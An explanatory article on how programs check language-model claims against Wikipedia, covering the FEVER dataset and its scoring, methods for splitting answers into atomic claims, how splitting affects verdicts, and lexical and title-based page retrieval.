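# Checking language-model claims against Wikipedia: how sentences are retrieved, ranked and judged, and where the method fails

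## What does it mean to check a claim against Wikipedia?

Checking a claim against Wikipedia means looking for sentences in the encyclopedia that bear on the claim and deciding whether they support it, contradict it or leave it open. People often do this by hand, but researchers have also built programs to do it, which they use to test what language models, the systems behind chatbots, have written.

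Such tests are necessary because a model writes a false date in the same tone as a true one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to training and the usual benchmarks, which reward a model for guessing when it is uncertain, much as an exam rewards a student who never leaves a blank. Better models still guess. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had answered 67.2% of the questions on the company's knowledge test correctly, the highest share it had measured, but had attempted 72.6% of the remaining questions instead of declining to answer. Some models guess far less. The test's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, whether wrong, partial or withheld. On the leaderboard for a revised version of the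 test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the lowest rate is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A low rate means that a model usually declines to answer when it does not know, but the rate does not identify which of the model's answers are wrong.

Unlike test questions, a language model's ordinary answers come with no answer key. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers at the British charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the replies by hand. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current. The charity's first report covers 22 questions, which suggests how little can be checked manually. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, then used a second model to check claims from them. Wikipedia supported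 68.4% of the claims on subjects it covers, contradicted 1.2%, and did not settle the remaining 30.5%.

### From an answer to a verdict

An automatic check has four steps. The program splits the language model's answer into short claims. For each claim, it finds Wikipedia pages that may be relevant, ranks the sentences on those pages by how well they fit the claim, and keeps the top few. Then it judges whether those sentences support the claim, refute it, or do neither.

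This method joins two lines of research. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) surveys systems built for FEVER, a large dataset of claims about Wikipedia topics. Most of these systems retrieve pages, then sentences, then classify the claim. They don't need to split text into claims because the dataset supplies claims one at a time. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes a version for longer model outputs that splits the text into claims, retrieves evidence, and verifies each claim against it. FActScore, a 2023 measure of how many of a text's claims Wikipedia supports, had introduced that scheme.

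*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into finding sources that bear on a claim and deciding what those sources establish. The distinction matters because a better search engine does not help a program that misinterprets the sources it finds.

*Stick to What You Know* (2026) studies how to train models on facts they already know. Its pipeline extracts atomic claims (short statements that each carry one piece of information), retrieves the top five pieces of evidence from Wikipedia, and labels each claim True, False or Not known. The study uses this pipeline both to grade finished models and to prepare training data, so a checking error can affect the next model's training as well as a score.

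Suppose that a model, asked about the Rodney King riots, gives this constructed answer:

> The Rodney King riots began in 1992 in the most populous county in the USA and lasted two months.

Two Wikipedia sentences are relevant to the claim, both from the opening example in *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the dataset. The sentence from the Los Angeles riots page describes "The 1992 Los Angeles riots, also known as the Rodney King riots" as a series of lootings, arsons and other disturbances "that occurred in Los Angeles County, California in April and May 1992". The sentence from the Los Angeles County page states that the county "is the most populous county in the USA".

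The answer contains three claims:

- *The Rodney King riots began in 1992.* The page on the riots gives the year outright. The difficulty is to reach that page, whose title has "Los Angeles" in it where the claim has "Rodney King".
- *The Rodney King riots began in the most populous county in the USA.* Neither sentence is enough alone. One places the riots in Los Angeles County and the other gives that county's rank, so a program has to find both pages and combine them.
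- *The Rodney King riots lasted two months.* The phrase "in April and May 1992" looks like evidence, since it is about the timing of the riots and names two months. But riots that began at the end of April and stopped a few days later would fit the phrase just as well. The sentence resembles the claim without supporting it.

### What the three verdicts mean

The usual verdicts are supported, refuted and not enough information. Under Song and colleagues' definitions, a claim is supported when the evidence supports every part of it and contradicts none, and refuted when the evidence contradicts any part. The check is inconclusive in the remaining cases, where the evidence does not address some part of the claim or different pieces of evidence conflict.

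Current work keeps the strict requirement that every part of a claim must hold. In the experiments of *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the verifier (the model that reads the claim and the evidence and gives the verdict) may answer "supported" only if the cited passages establish the whole claim. Partial evidence counts as not enough information, and a passage's high rank in the search results is not treated as evidence.

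Refuting a claim often requires an inference. In an example from Thorne and colleagues, a sentence calling Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island refutes the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai. The sentence doesn't mention Fiji, but an island in Hawaii cannot also be Fiji's largest. Under their guidelines, however, a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships. The correct label is "not enough information". Many readers would probably have marked that claim false based on what they already knew about Shakira, but annotators were told not to use such knowledge.

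All three verdicts describe how a claim relates to a source. Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels "true" and "false" because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting. They told the claim writers that some of the Wikipedia text might be inaccurate and that correcting it was not the writers' job. A claim that repeats a Wikipedia error is therefore labeled "supported". A true claim about something Wikipedia leaves out is labeled "not enough information".

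The third verdict, NotEnoughInfo, also covers two situations that are easy to confuse. FEVER's annotators used it to mean that nothing in Wikipedia would settle the claim. A program gives it after checking only the few sentences it retrieved, so a sentence that would settle the claim may be on a page it didn't check.

Some measures merge "refuted" and "not enough information" into one category, "unsupported". Song and colleagues did so after human annotators, working with web search results, found only 9 contradicted claims among 320. The merged category is convenient, but its size is easily mistaken for the share of false claims. By Saeed and Razniewski's figures, 31.7% of gpt-5-mini's claims were unsupported in this sense, more than twenty times the share that the check found to be contradicted.

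### Building FEVER

FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) is a 2018 dataset of 185,445 labeled claims. Researchers still use it. Pavlíček and colleagues drew part of their test material from it in November 2026. Its design established much of the field's vocabulary.

Thorne and colleagues sampled sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages in a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia. An annotator received one sentence and wrote claims from it, each containing a single piece of information. So that the claims didn't just paraphrase the sentence, the annotator could also use the opening sentences of pages linked from it. For example, an annotator could combine a sentence listing India's neighbours with the opening of the page on China to write the claim that India shares a land border with the world's most populous country.

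The annotators then altered their claims in six ways. They rephrased a claim, negated it, made it more specific or more general, or replaced something in it with a similar or a dissimilar thing. For example, they could change "Barack Obama toured the UK" to say that he visited France, a similar substitution, or that he attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner, a dissimilar one. Only some of the altered claims were still true. Most annotators negated claims by just inserting "not", so the team redesigned the interface to discourage this.

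Labelling was a separate task. The labellers knew which page a claim had come from but not which sentence, so they had to look for evidence as a checker would. The interface showed them the introductions of that page and of the pages linked from it, and they could add any other Wikipedia page. For supported and refuted claims, they recorded the sentences that justified the label. They asked whether someone who had only those sentences would have good reason to believe or disbelieve the claim.

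For 16.82% of the claims in FEVER, the evidence had to combine several sentences, and for 12.15% it came from several pages. The claim about the most populous county is of this type. Because such claims are a minority, a program that handles only single sentences can still do fairly well on the whole dataset.

To measure agreement on the labels, five annotators each labelled 7,506 of the claims. Their agreement was 0.6841 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. That is respectable for a task in which the annotators had to find the evidence as well as read it, but it leaves some labels open to dispute. The researchers also checked 227 examples themselves and judged 91.2% to be correct. Most of the faulty examples had the right label but too little evidence to support it.

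A further check compared the ordinary annotators with experts who had no suggested time limit and searched the whole of Wikipedia. Precision is the share of selected items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that are selected. Measured against the experts' evidence, the ordinary annotators reached 95.42% precision and 72.36% recall. Much of what they missed does not matter. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, an expert listed 34 sentences, mostly entries from his filmography, any one of which might be enough.

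### Scoring the verdict together with its evidence

The gaps in the recorded evidence matter because FEVER grades evidence as well as labels. Each supported or refuted claim has one or more evidence sets, each a minimal group of sentences that settles the claim. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) defines the FEVER score as the percentage of claims for which a system gives the right label and also returns at least one complete evidence set. Claims whose correct label is "not enough information" need no evidence. A system that labelled the county claim "supported" but returned only the sentence about the riots would get no credit for that claim.

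The first system that Thorne and colleagues built gave the right label for 50.91% of the test claims, but only 31.87% when it also had to supply the evidence. It picked five pages and then five sentences by the words they shared with the claim, and a neural network used the sentences to choose a label. For about 19% of the claims, the label was right but the system hadn't found a complete set of the evidence that annotators had recorded. Some of these were presumably lucky guesses, since the test set has equal numbers of the three labels and random guessing gets a third of them right. In other cases the system had found valid evidence that the annotators had missed.

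A program that answered "not enough information" to every claim would have beaten the baseline's lower figure without using Wikipedia. It would score 33.33% on a balanced test set, because that answer needs no evidence.

These numbers are out of date. In a public competition in July 2018, the best of 23 teams reached a FEVER score of 64.21% on a new test set, compared with 27.45% for the baseline. The winner's label accuracy was 68.21%, so the gap between getting the label right and getting both the label and the evidence right had shrunk to four points. Other entries show how precision and recall trade off. The team from TU Darmstadt had an evidence recall of 85.19% and a precision of 23.61%, so it usually returned a complete set of evidence along with many irrelevant sentences. A team called Papelo had 92.18% precision and 50.02% recall. Darmstadt scored higher overall, 61.58% against 57.36%,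 under a rule that rewards a complete set and does not penalize extra sentences.

After the competition, Thorne and colleagues had volunteers examine evidence that the systems had returned but the dataset lacked. In the first 618 claims, they found 308 new evidence sets and 87 claims whose label should change from "not enough information" to "supported" or "refuted". A benchmark can therefore mark a correct verdict as wrong. At least one system had failed on each of the claims examined, so the proportions do not apply to the whole dataset.

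FEVER is in one respect easier than checking a chatbot. Its claims are short, averaging 9.4 tokens (words and punctuation marks), name their subject directly, and avoid pronouns and hedges, because the guidelines required this. Language models don't write under such guidelines, so a checker has to split their sentences into claims before searching.

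## How is a model's answer split into claims that can be checked?

Splitting an answer into claims, which researchers call decomposition, usually takes four steps. A program cuts the answer into sentences, removes anything no source could confirm or contradict, rewrites what remains so that each sentence makes sense on its own, and breaks the sentences into atomic claims. Some systems have a language model do these steps one at a time, others combine them in one prompt, and some skip a step.

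Suppose that the constructed answer about the Rodney King riots has a second sentence:

> The Rodney King riots began in 1992 in the most populous county in the USA and lasted two months. They took place in April and May and were a shameful episode, and visitors to the county should read about them.

Software can split this into two sentences without a language model. The first sentence is all factual. In the second, "a shameful episode" is an opinion and the remark about visitors is advice, so a filter for verifiable content keeps only this part of it: "They took place in April and May". That fragment is useless for a search because it lacks the name of the riots and the year. The program can use the previous sentence to rewrite it as "The Rodney King riots took place in April and May 1992", a step called decontextualisation. The first sentence yields the three claims already discussed,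 about the year, the county and the duration, so there are four claims to check.

A careless program might instead produce these two:

- *They took place in April and May.*
- *The Rodney King riots began in a county in the USA.*

Because the pronoun is unresolved, the search has only the names of two months to work with, and it may return sentences about unrelated events in those months. The error in the other claim is harder to notice because the claim is true, names the riots, and is supported by the sentence from the Los Angeles riots page. But the split dropped "the most populous", so the program isn't prompted to look up the county's rank. If the model had written "the least populous county in the USA", the same split would have led to the same verdict.

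Real systems make both kinds of error. Song and colleagues ran FActScore's method on a biography of Lanny Flaherty and got the claim "His notable film credits include The Game", which doesn't identify whose credits they are. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) illustrate the lost qualifier in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* with a sentence that calls Miller "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies". A program might extract the claim that Miller "has been described as an architect", and a search could then find a John Miller who designs buildings. The verdict would be "supported", as it would be for the full sentence about Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, but the evidence would concern the wrong man.

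### What to keep and how much context to add

How much a filter should throw out depends on the kind of text. In *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024), annotators sorted 2,907 sentences from long answers in Chinese. They classed 2,484 as facts, 258 as opinions, 64 as instructions and the rest as other types, such as rhetorical questions. Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators found a factual claim in only 63% of the sentences in Microsoft Copilot's answers. Song and colleagues counted about two verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's biographies and 0.03 in its stories. A checker can therefore manage without a filter on biographies, but on a short story it would mark the events of the plot as factual errors.

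Whether a sentence is checkable can depend on the text around it, so a program that sees only the sentence sometimes has to guess. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of the list item "Investing in renewable energy sources", which is advice if the list is about what businesses should do, and a factual statement if the list is about what one company has done.

Decontextualisation has a similar problem, since a claim can look complete and still lack important context. In another of their examples, John Smith argues for government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles, and a program extracts "John Smith supports government regulations". The claim makes sense by itself, but a search might find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare, and the program would then refute a claim that came from an accurate sentence. A claim can also look incomplete without causing a problem.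 "The court" that halted the Florida recount and helped secure Bush's presidency can only be the US Supreme Court, so a search will probably find the right case.

Metropolitansky and Larson therefore test whether missing context affects the result. They write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence for each version, and compare the verdicts. They count missing context as a fault if it changes the verdict, or if, as with Miller, both versions are supported but the evidence for the short one doesn't support the full one. When they applied this test with two search engines, roughly a fifth of the claims from each of four extraction methods were faulty.

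### How small is an atomic claim?

Zhang and colleagues list four properties of an atomic claim. It cannot be divided further without loss of meaning, it carries enough information to be unambiguous, it is verifiable, and it doesn't depend on context. In practice, it is hard to decide where to stop dividing. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides naturally into one claim per state, but could be divided further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". They left atomicity out of their criteria for good claims partly for this reason.

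The claim about the most populous county combines two pieces of information, where the riots began and how that place ranks, and would be easier to check as two claims. But the answer never names the county, so a program would have to supply "Los Angeles County" itself to separate them, and would then be checking a statement the model hadn't made.

FActScore prompts a language model to break each sentence into "independent facts" and shows it eight worked examples. The model isn't trained for this task, so the examples largely determine how finely it divides a sentence. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) compared several splitting methods on biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models, counting the claims that another model judged the source sentence to support. FActScore's prompt gave about 32 such claims per biography, and a prompt from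 WiCE, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia, gave 20. The paper's own prompt gave 42. That prompt's examples follow Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, so that each claim states one property of a thing or one relation between two things.

This count favours fine division by design, so we cannot use it to judge whether 42 claims make for a better check than 20. But the choice of splitter does affect the result, since the same biographies received different FActScores with different splitters.

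Splitting an answer very finely also produces overlapping claims. Song and colleagues show this with SAFE, a 2024 method that reuses FActScore's prompt. From one statement about Longwood House, SAFE extracted that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the last claim is true, the other three are too, so a single fact counts four times in the score.

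### VeriScore, Claimify and CREDENCE

VeriScore, Song and colleagues' method, aims to extract verifiable claims rather than the smallest possible ones. They define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, together with the modifiers needed to identify it, such as a time, a place or a relative clause. VeriScore would keep the statement that Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in California in 1993 whole, while a strict atomic splitter would divide it into several claims. Some statements would lose their point if they were split at all, such as Song and colleagues' example that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct and not political disagreement.

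When VeriScore's model extracts claims from a sentence, it also reads up to three sentences before it and one after it, along with the user's question if there is one. This context lets it replace pronouns during extraction, without a separate rewriting step.

Song and colleagues asked three annotators to compare VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's, and the annotators chose VeriScore's 93% of the time. This result is less decisive than it sounds because the annotators were looking for the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which VeriScore was built to produce. To save time and money, the researchers also ran SAFE without its final step, which removes claims not worth checking. They had found that this step also removes verifiable claims, but without it SAFE was unlikely to do well on this criterion.

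Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson developed at Microsoft, works in separate stages. A language model selects the verifiable content of each sentence, deals with ambiguity, and then extracts claims. The ambiguity stage distinguishes it from other methods. For example, a sentence might credit AI with progress in renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B. This could mean that both companies benefited in both fields, or that each benefited in one. If the context explains that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, most readers would assign one field to each company, and Claimify rewrites the sentence that way. If the context doesn't help, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. It also puts inferred words in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", because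 they are less reliable than what the sentence states.

Dropping a sentence avoids checking something that the author may not have meant, but any error in that sentence then goes unnoticed. To measure how much each method leaves out, Metropolitansky and Larson had a model break each sentence into small elements, mark which were verifiable, and check whether the extracted claims covered each element. VeriScore's claims covered 56.1% of the verifiable elements, compared with 87.6% for Claimify and 87.4% for SAFE. But VeriScore also left out or merely implied 96.9% of the unverifiable elements, compared with 88.8% for Claimify and 26.2% for SAFE. About 99% of the claims from both Claimify and VeriScore followed from the source text. These results come from one dataset and one model, GPT-4o, and Claimify's own developers chose the criteria.

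*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) prompts an ordinary language model to split the answer, then checks the resulting claims with rules. It uses a grammatical parser to look for claims that contain more than one assertion, pattern matching to look for missing names, dates and numbers, and a similarity score to find duplicates. A second set of rules repairs the problems, and if any remain, the language model gets one more attempt.

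CREDENCE's worked example is a sentence about Albert Einstein's theory of special relativity and his Nobel Prize. The splitter produces the claim "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921". The rule for missing names does not flag it, because "Albert Einstein" still appears in the other claim. A separate check on each claim detects the pronoun, and the repair can restore the name because it is in the original sentence. CREDENCE takes one sentence at a time, so it could not recover the name of the riots from "They took place in April and May".

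The repair rules work less well on outside material than on the researchers' own. On 100 sentences in the style of social media, they reduced the share of claims with more than one assertion from 13.8% to 5.7% for Phi-3-mini, a small language model. But Tran and colleagues built those sentences with the same conjunction logic as the rules, and they warn against generalizing from them. On 1,000 sentences that Wikipedia editors had split by hand, the rules did not change the share for either Phi-3-mini (4.7%) or Qwen3-8B, another small model (6.6%).

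### Does splitting improve the verdicts?

A checker that splits a passage has to combine the verdicts on the pieces. Under a common rule, the passage counts as supported only if every piece does. The more pieces there are, the more likely the checker is to reject a correct passage by mistake. Suppose all four claims about the riots were true, and the verifier judges each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that it gets all four right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%, so it would reject a correct passage almost one time in five. With eight true claims, the chance of getting them all right falls to 66%.

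If exactly one of the four claims is false, the verifier accepts the passage only if it wrongly accepts that claim and correctly accepts the other three, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95³, or about 4%. Splitting under this rule therefore makes a checker stricter, and it helps with true passages only if the pieces are much easier to judge than the whole. A verifier that accepts 90% of true passages when judging them whole would need to accept 97.4% of true claims to do as well on passages split into four.

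Errors are rarely independent. One misleading page can cause several wrong verdicts, and when errors cluster like this, more true passages pass the check than the calculation suggests. FActScore doesn't have this problem in the same way because it reports the share of supported claims. One wrong verdict in four changes its score by 25 percentage points but doesn't cause the whole passage to fail.

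*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduces a small model for checking claims against documents, also tests whether splitting claims improves accuracy. It uses ten datasets in which people had labelled claims, most of them written by language models, as supported or unsupported by given documents. GPT-4 judged each claim whole and then in pieces, typically two to four per claim, with a split claim counted as supported only if every piece was. Splitting raised its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims, from 75.3% to 75.6%. It also raised the cost of the run from $107 to $212, and multiplied time and cost by two to four on individual datasets. For seven smaller checkers, the change in balanced accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. Decontextualisation, which rewrites a claim so that it can be understood on its own, made no difference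 to GPT-4's accuracy, though it changed between 11% and 57% of the claims in the datasets where context mattered.

That is good evidence that GPT-4 could judge a compound claim without splitting it first. But in this test the verifier already had the right documents, and *MiniCheck* notes that splitting may still be necessary for finding evidence. In the riots example, a verifier with both Wikipedia sentences might well judge the whole answer correctly, but a search that uses the whole answer as its query might not find the page on Los Angeles County.

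In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) suggest that the results are mixed because different verifiers suit claims of different sizes. They define a claim's atomicity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of pieces of information in it. A claim with one piece has atomicity 0 and a claim with four has atomicity 2, so a higher number means a less atomic claim. They measured each verifier's confidence as the gap between the probabilities it assigns to "True" and "False". With retrieved evidence, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was most confident on claims with one piece, while a smaller T5 model trained for fact-checking was most confident on claims with four. They also cite a 2024 study by Hu and colleagues, which found that splitting helps weak verifiers more than strong ones.

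If the best claim size depends on the verifier, a splitter could learn that size. Lu and colleagues' method, dynamic decomposition, trains a small network to decide whether a language model should split each claim in two. The network receives a reward when the verifier is more confident about the two halves than about the original. The reward uses confidence instead of accuracy because no one has labelled the new pieces.

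The substitution works only sometimes. For two- and four-piece claims from PerplexityAI's answers, accuracy rose by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. For claims from ChatGPT, the verifier's confidence rose but its accuracy hardly improved. On four-piece ChatGPT claims with retrieved evidence, dynamic decomposition had an accuracy of 0.652, while the four splitters it was compared with scored between 0.809 and 0.887.

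Those higher figures are suspicious too. When the verifier worked from a few examples instead of retrieved evidence, all four of the other splitters scored exactly 0.835 on the same claims. Most likely, the verifier rejected every claim. When a claim combines four statements, at least one is usually false, and the claim passes only if every statement does, so a verifier can score well by rejecting everything. Lu and colleagues also tested Wanner and colleagues' Russell-style splitter, which had produced the most claims in the earlier count. On PerplexityAI's claims with retrieved evidence, it had the lowest accuracy of the five methods at every claim size.

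In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) train the language model that does the splitting. They first train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 13,700 splits by a Llama model fifty times its size, then use reinforcement learning with a reward that has three equal parts. The first part is for correct formatting. The second is a score from another language model, which rates the claims against a checklist that includes, for instance, whether they keep all necessary qualifiers. The third depends on the verifier and equals 1 − (p − ℓ)², where ℓ is 1 if the original sentence is supported and 0 if it isn't, and p is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the verifier assigns to the claims. A single very low probability reduces the geometric mean sharply, so the formula is a softer version of the rule that every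 claim must pass.

The researchers compared splitters on six test sets. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each verdict (supported or not supported) and averages the two results.

| Splitter | Average number of claims per text | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt, 8B model | 22.92 | 65.51 |
| VeriScore's prompt, 8B model | 8.33 | 69.76 |
| Dynamic decomposition, 70B model | 1.66 | 65.91 |
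| Magomere and colleagues' prompt, untrained 8B model | 7.75 | 69.17 |
| The same prompt, untrained 70B model | 8.20 | 71.30 |
| Magomere and colleagues' trained 8B model | 8.14 | 71.75 |

The methods that split answers the most and the least have the lowest scores. Dynamic decomposition ran with a different verifier, so its score isn't directly comparable, but its failures fit the pattern. It left long Copilot answers almost whole, which makes a single wrong detail easy to miss, and the verifier caught only 8% of the unsupported answers.

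Training raised the average score, but the gains came only from the four of six test sets that belong to the same collection as the training data. On the other two, the trained model did slightly worse than its untrained version, with 67.2% against 68.6% on one and 59.2% against 60.0% on the other. The untrained 70-billion-parameter model came within half a point of the trained one overall, so the main benefit of training may be that a small model can perform about as well as a larger one.

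*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits only some sentences. Its program lists the pairs of entities that a sentence links and treats them as a network. If the network is connected and no two entities are more than three links apart, the verifier judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise, it judges each link separately. Any links that the evidence doesn't settle become new claims, each with its own search.

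On 2,468 sentences covered by all the compared systems, ElementCheck and VeriScore performed almost equally at separating supported claims from unsupported ones, with balanced accuracies of 73.8% and 74.4%. When the systems also had to distinguish refuted claims from those with not enough information, ElementCheck led by 57.1% to 51.8%. The network seems to contribute little to this lead. In a separate test, using it to choose which sentences to split scored less than one point higher than choosing the same number at random.

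The second search matters much more. In a version without the network rule, adding this search raised the share of unsupported sentences that the program caught from 16% to 52%. Retrieving more results for the original sentence didn't help. This fits the caveat in *MiniCheck*. The case for splitting sentences to help the verifier judge them is weak, at least with a verifier as capable as GPT-4, but the case for splitting them to find evidence is stronger.

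### When true claims make a false paragraph

A text can be wrong even when each of its claims is correctly judged to be supported. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked a Llama 2 model for a biography of Dick Hanley, and it described a man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has pages on two people of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and a figure from American football who died in 1970. Every claim in the biography is supported by one page or the other, so its FActScore is 100%, but no such man existed. Decontextualisation wouldn't have caught the mistake, because replacing "he" with "Dick Hanley" doesn't specify which of the two men is meant.

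Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, restores some of the connections that splitting removes. It groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, finds the Wikipedia page that best matches the group, and accepts evidence from that page only. The score is still the share of supported claims. For Dick Hanley, either the claim about his birth or the one about his death must now fail. The score for a biography that mixed three men named John Hemming dropped from 100% to 71%.

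Chiang and Lee tested how often models mix up people who share a name. They collected 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia, then gave language models the top five search results for each name and asked for a biography. When human annotators grouped and checked the claims, two open models, Llama and Tulu, scored 8% to 16% lower than under FActScore. ChatGPT mixed people up much less. The researchers chose the names to provoke this error, so it is presumably rarer in ordinary biographies.

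Splitting can also lose the order of events. For example, the made-up sentence "Einstein received the Nobel Prize before he published the theory of special relativity" is false, since the theory dates from 1905 and the prize from 1921. But it splits into two true claims, that Einstein received the prize and that he published the theory, so checking only those claims will miss the error.

Splitting a sentence can also remove a cause. Tran and colleagues split "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" into one claim about the database and one about the website. They note that the website claim has lost its time, but it has also lost its cause. CREDENCE's rules don't detect the missing cause because they check for missing names and numbers. The rules also make this loss more likely, since they treat a "because" clause as a sign that a claim needs splitting.

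Magomere and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring their model to list the relations that give a sentence its meaning, including cause, time, comparison and attribution, before it extracts claims. The model must then preserve those relations. Their experiments vary the training but not this step, so they don't show how much the step contributes. Wang and colleagues give the verifier the full sentence even when it judges the links separately, so a "because" or a "before" remains visible. Both methods work sentence by sentence, and both groups say they may miss connections between sentences. For example, if a model writes that the database crashed and begins the next sentence with "As a result", the causal claim depends on both sentences.

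## How are the right pages found, and how much depends on the search engine?

Once a program has split an answer into claims, it has to find the Wikipedia pages relevant to each one. The copy of Wikipedia that comes with FEVER has 5.4 million pages, far too many for a model to read for every claim. So the program first uses a quick comparison to pick a small set, often five to a hundred pages, and runs the slower steps only on those. If the right page isn't in that set, the verifier can't correct the error, however accurate it is.

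### Searching by shared words

Lexical retrieval looks for pages that use the same words as the claim, and gives rare words more weight. In TF-IDF, short for "term frequency-inverse document frequency", the weight of a word t on a page d is

tf(t, d) × log(N / df(t))

where tf(t, d) is the number of times the word appears on the page, N is the number of pages in the collection, and df(t) is the number of pages that contain the word. Take a collection of 5 million pages and logarithms to base 10. If "county" appears on 500,000 pages, each use of it has a weight of log 10, or 1. If "riots" appears on 5,000 pages, each use has a weight of log 1,000, or 3. A word that appears on every page has a weight of 0.

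The claim and the page each become a list of weights, with one entry for every word in the vocabulary. The program then calculates the cosine of the two lists, c and d:

Σ cₜdₜ / (√Σcₜ² × √Σdₜ²)

Only words that appear in both texts add to the numerator. The denominator corrects for length, so that a long page doesn't score higher just by having more words. The result is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same weighted proportions. Thorne and colleagues used this method in the first FEVER system, and counted pairs of neighbouring words as well as single words. This makes "Rodney King" a separate term, which a page about some other King doesn't match.

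BM25, a later formula that is still common, adds up the following for each word of the claim:

IDF(t) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

IDF(t) is a rarity weight much like the logarithm above, f is how many times the word appears on the page, L is the page's length, and A is the average page length. The settings k and b are often 1.2 and 0.75. With those values, the part after IDF(t) gives 1 for a single use of the word on a page of average length, 1.38 for two uses and 1.96 for ten, and it never exceeds 2.2. Using "riots" ten times therefore helps a page only about twice as much as using it once. On a page twice the average length, a single use gives 0.71.

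Both formulas have trouble with the claim that the Rodney King riots began in the most populous county in the USA. The page on the riots is fairly easy to find, since it contains "Rodney King riots". The page on Los Angeles County shares only "most populous", "county" and "USA" with the claim, and many pages about American counties use those words. The page on King County, Washington, the most populous county in that state, even matches "King". The words "Los Angeles" would single out the right page, but they appear on the page about the riots, not in the claim. A person would read that page and then look up the county, but a program that searches only once, with the claim as its query, can't use what the first page says to find the second.

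Thorne and colleagues measured how often their TF-IDF search found all the pages needed for at least one complete set of evidence. The middle column below gives this coverage for claims labelled "supported" or "refuted". The last column gives the accuracy that a perfect verifier could reach on all claims if it needed evidence to assign either label. The remaining third of the claims need no evidence, so this ceiling is (1 + 2 × coverage) / 3.

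| Pages retrieved | Claims with complete evidence (%) | Ceiling on accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.3 | 50.2 |
| 5 | 55.3 | 70.2 |
| 10 | 65.9 | 77.2 |
| 25 | 75.9 | 83.9 |
| 50 | 82.5 | 88.3 |
| 100 | 86.6 | 91.1 |

The ceilings agree with the published ones except at fifty pages, where the paper gives 90.1%. The first FEVER system used five pages, so it lost the evidence for almost half of these claims before it examined any sentences. Using a hundred pages recovers the evidence for most of them, but the next step then has to sort through twenty times as many pages, and 13% of the claims still lack complete evidence. The researchers checked 961 of the system's wrong answers by hand and found that its search had retrieved no correct evidence in 58% of them.

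### Looking up names

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because a simpler method soon did much better. Most Wikipedia pages are about one thing and have its name as their title, so a program can look for pages whose titles match the names in a claim.

*UKP-Athene* (Hanselowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes how the TU Darmstadt team found pages in the 2018 competition. A grammatical parser finds every noun phrase in the claim. Some titles aren't noun phrases, so the program also tries all the words before the main verb, and the whole claim. For "Down With Love is a 2003 comedy film", the parser finds "Love" and "a 2003 comedy film", and only taking the words before the main verb gives the film's title. The program sends each phrase to MediaWiki's search interface, which searches the live Wikipedia, and keeps the seven best matches. Because the live site had changed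 since FEVER's 2017 copy, the program also looks for exact matches among the titles in the copy. It then discards any page whose title contains words that aren't in the claim, ignoring word endings and anything in parentheses.

The team reported a retrieval accuracy of 93.55%, against 70.20% for Thorne and colleagues' baseline. The baseline figure matches the table's ceiling for five pages, so the two results can be put on the table's scale. On that scale, the new method found complete evidence for about 90% of the claims that needed it, up from 55%. Keeping three matches per phrase instead of seven lowered its accuracy by less than a percentage point. The comparison with the baseline slightly favors the new method because the two methods return different numbers of pages. *BEVERS* (DeHaven and Scott, 2023) rejects retrieval accuracy as a measure for that reason.

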